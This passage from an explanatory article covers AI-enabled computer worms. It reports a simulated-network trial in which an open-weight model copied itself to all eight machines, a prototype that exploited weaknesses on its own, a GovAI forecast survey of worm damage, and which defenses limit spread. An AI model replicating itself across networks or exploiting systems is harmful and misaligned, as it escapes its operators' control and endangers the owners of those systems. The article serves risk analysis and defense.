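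According to Nolan, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed every step in Anthropic's simulated network, and it is larger than the models the warning is about. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. His objection is a good reason not to infer a real infection rate from the trial, but a weaker reason to dismiss concerns about self-copying AI in general, because the Toronto prototype had to find and exploit weaknesses itself.

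One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the more realistic near-term danger was criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. That fits what the NCSC has seen. The two kinds of spread could also combine, since a person who opens the wrong file can let a worm into a network it could not have entered from outside.

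### What the GovAI survey covers

The most detailed attempt to quantify the risk from AI-enabled worms is a survey by Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, but it does not cover social engineering. They asked what would happen if AI helped people develop "elite exploits", which work on more than 10 million computers, give the attacker a high level of control and need no action by the victim.

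The first round, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight security experts. They considered a scenario in which openly released AI models without safeguards enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
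| Chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more, without further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, in the AI scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, in the AI scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The increases are more informative than the dollar amounts. Halstead and Righetti find the figures without AI progress implausible, because WannaCry and NotPetya suggest average damage on the order of $1 billion a year. They also surveyed only a small sample of experts who were easy to reach. Since then, AI has become much better at developing exploits, and they now consider the respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach this level too conservative.

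The survey excludes phishing and social engineering, so it cannot be used to estimate how much persuasive AI would add to the risk. Its authors expect that worms needing a victim's help would spread more slowly and less widely, because many people won't do what the worm needs and defenders can warn the rest. But they mention such worms as a possible route to comparable harm, and say that AI might gain the necessary ability before it could develop elite exploits.

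The part of the survey about attackers' motives does bear on deception. Respondents estimated the chance that at least one attacker of a given type would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to. For hobbyist hackers, the median was 90 percent among experts and 99 percent among superforecasters. For experienced teams of about ten, such as criminal groups, the medians were 60 and 90 percent, while Halstead and Righetti's own estimate was 4 percent. These figures come from a second round that included only four experts. Still, both groups and Halstead and Righetti agreed that someone among the many low-skilled hackers would almost certainly try. If AI made deceptive worms easy to build, there would probably be people willing to release them.

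### Which defenses would still work

Defenses that lower *k*, *s* or *d* don't require anyone to see through a convincing message.

| Defense | Factor it lowers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how many new people an account can contact | *k* | Modeled for Nimda, not tested on a deceptive worm |
| Revoking an app's or account's access | *k* | Ended the Google Docs worm within about an hour |
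| Sandboxes and fewer permissions | *s* | Stopped AgentWorm completely |
| Blocking programs by file type | *d* | No infections through Vermont's mail system during Sobig.F |
| Filters that judge the content | *d* | Good in tests, but attackers can adapt |
| Training | *p* | Clicks fell from 13.8 to 12.0 percent |

A limit on new contacts slows a worm but lowers *k* only if someone finds the infected account in time. If an account can write to five new people a day and its provider recovers it after two days, *k* is 10 instead of 50. When filters are also in place, neither defense has to be nearly perfect. In the example with the apparent friend, filters would have to stop 77 percent of messages to bring R down to 1, instead of more than 95 percent.

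File-type blocking does not stop a link or a request for money, and a sandbox does not protect someone who types a password into a fake website. A bank can delay an unusual payment, which gives the victim time to ask someone else about it.
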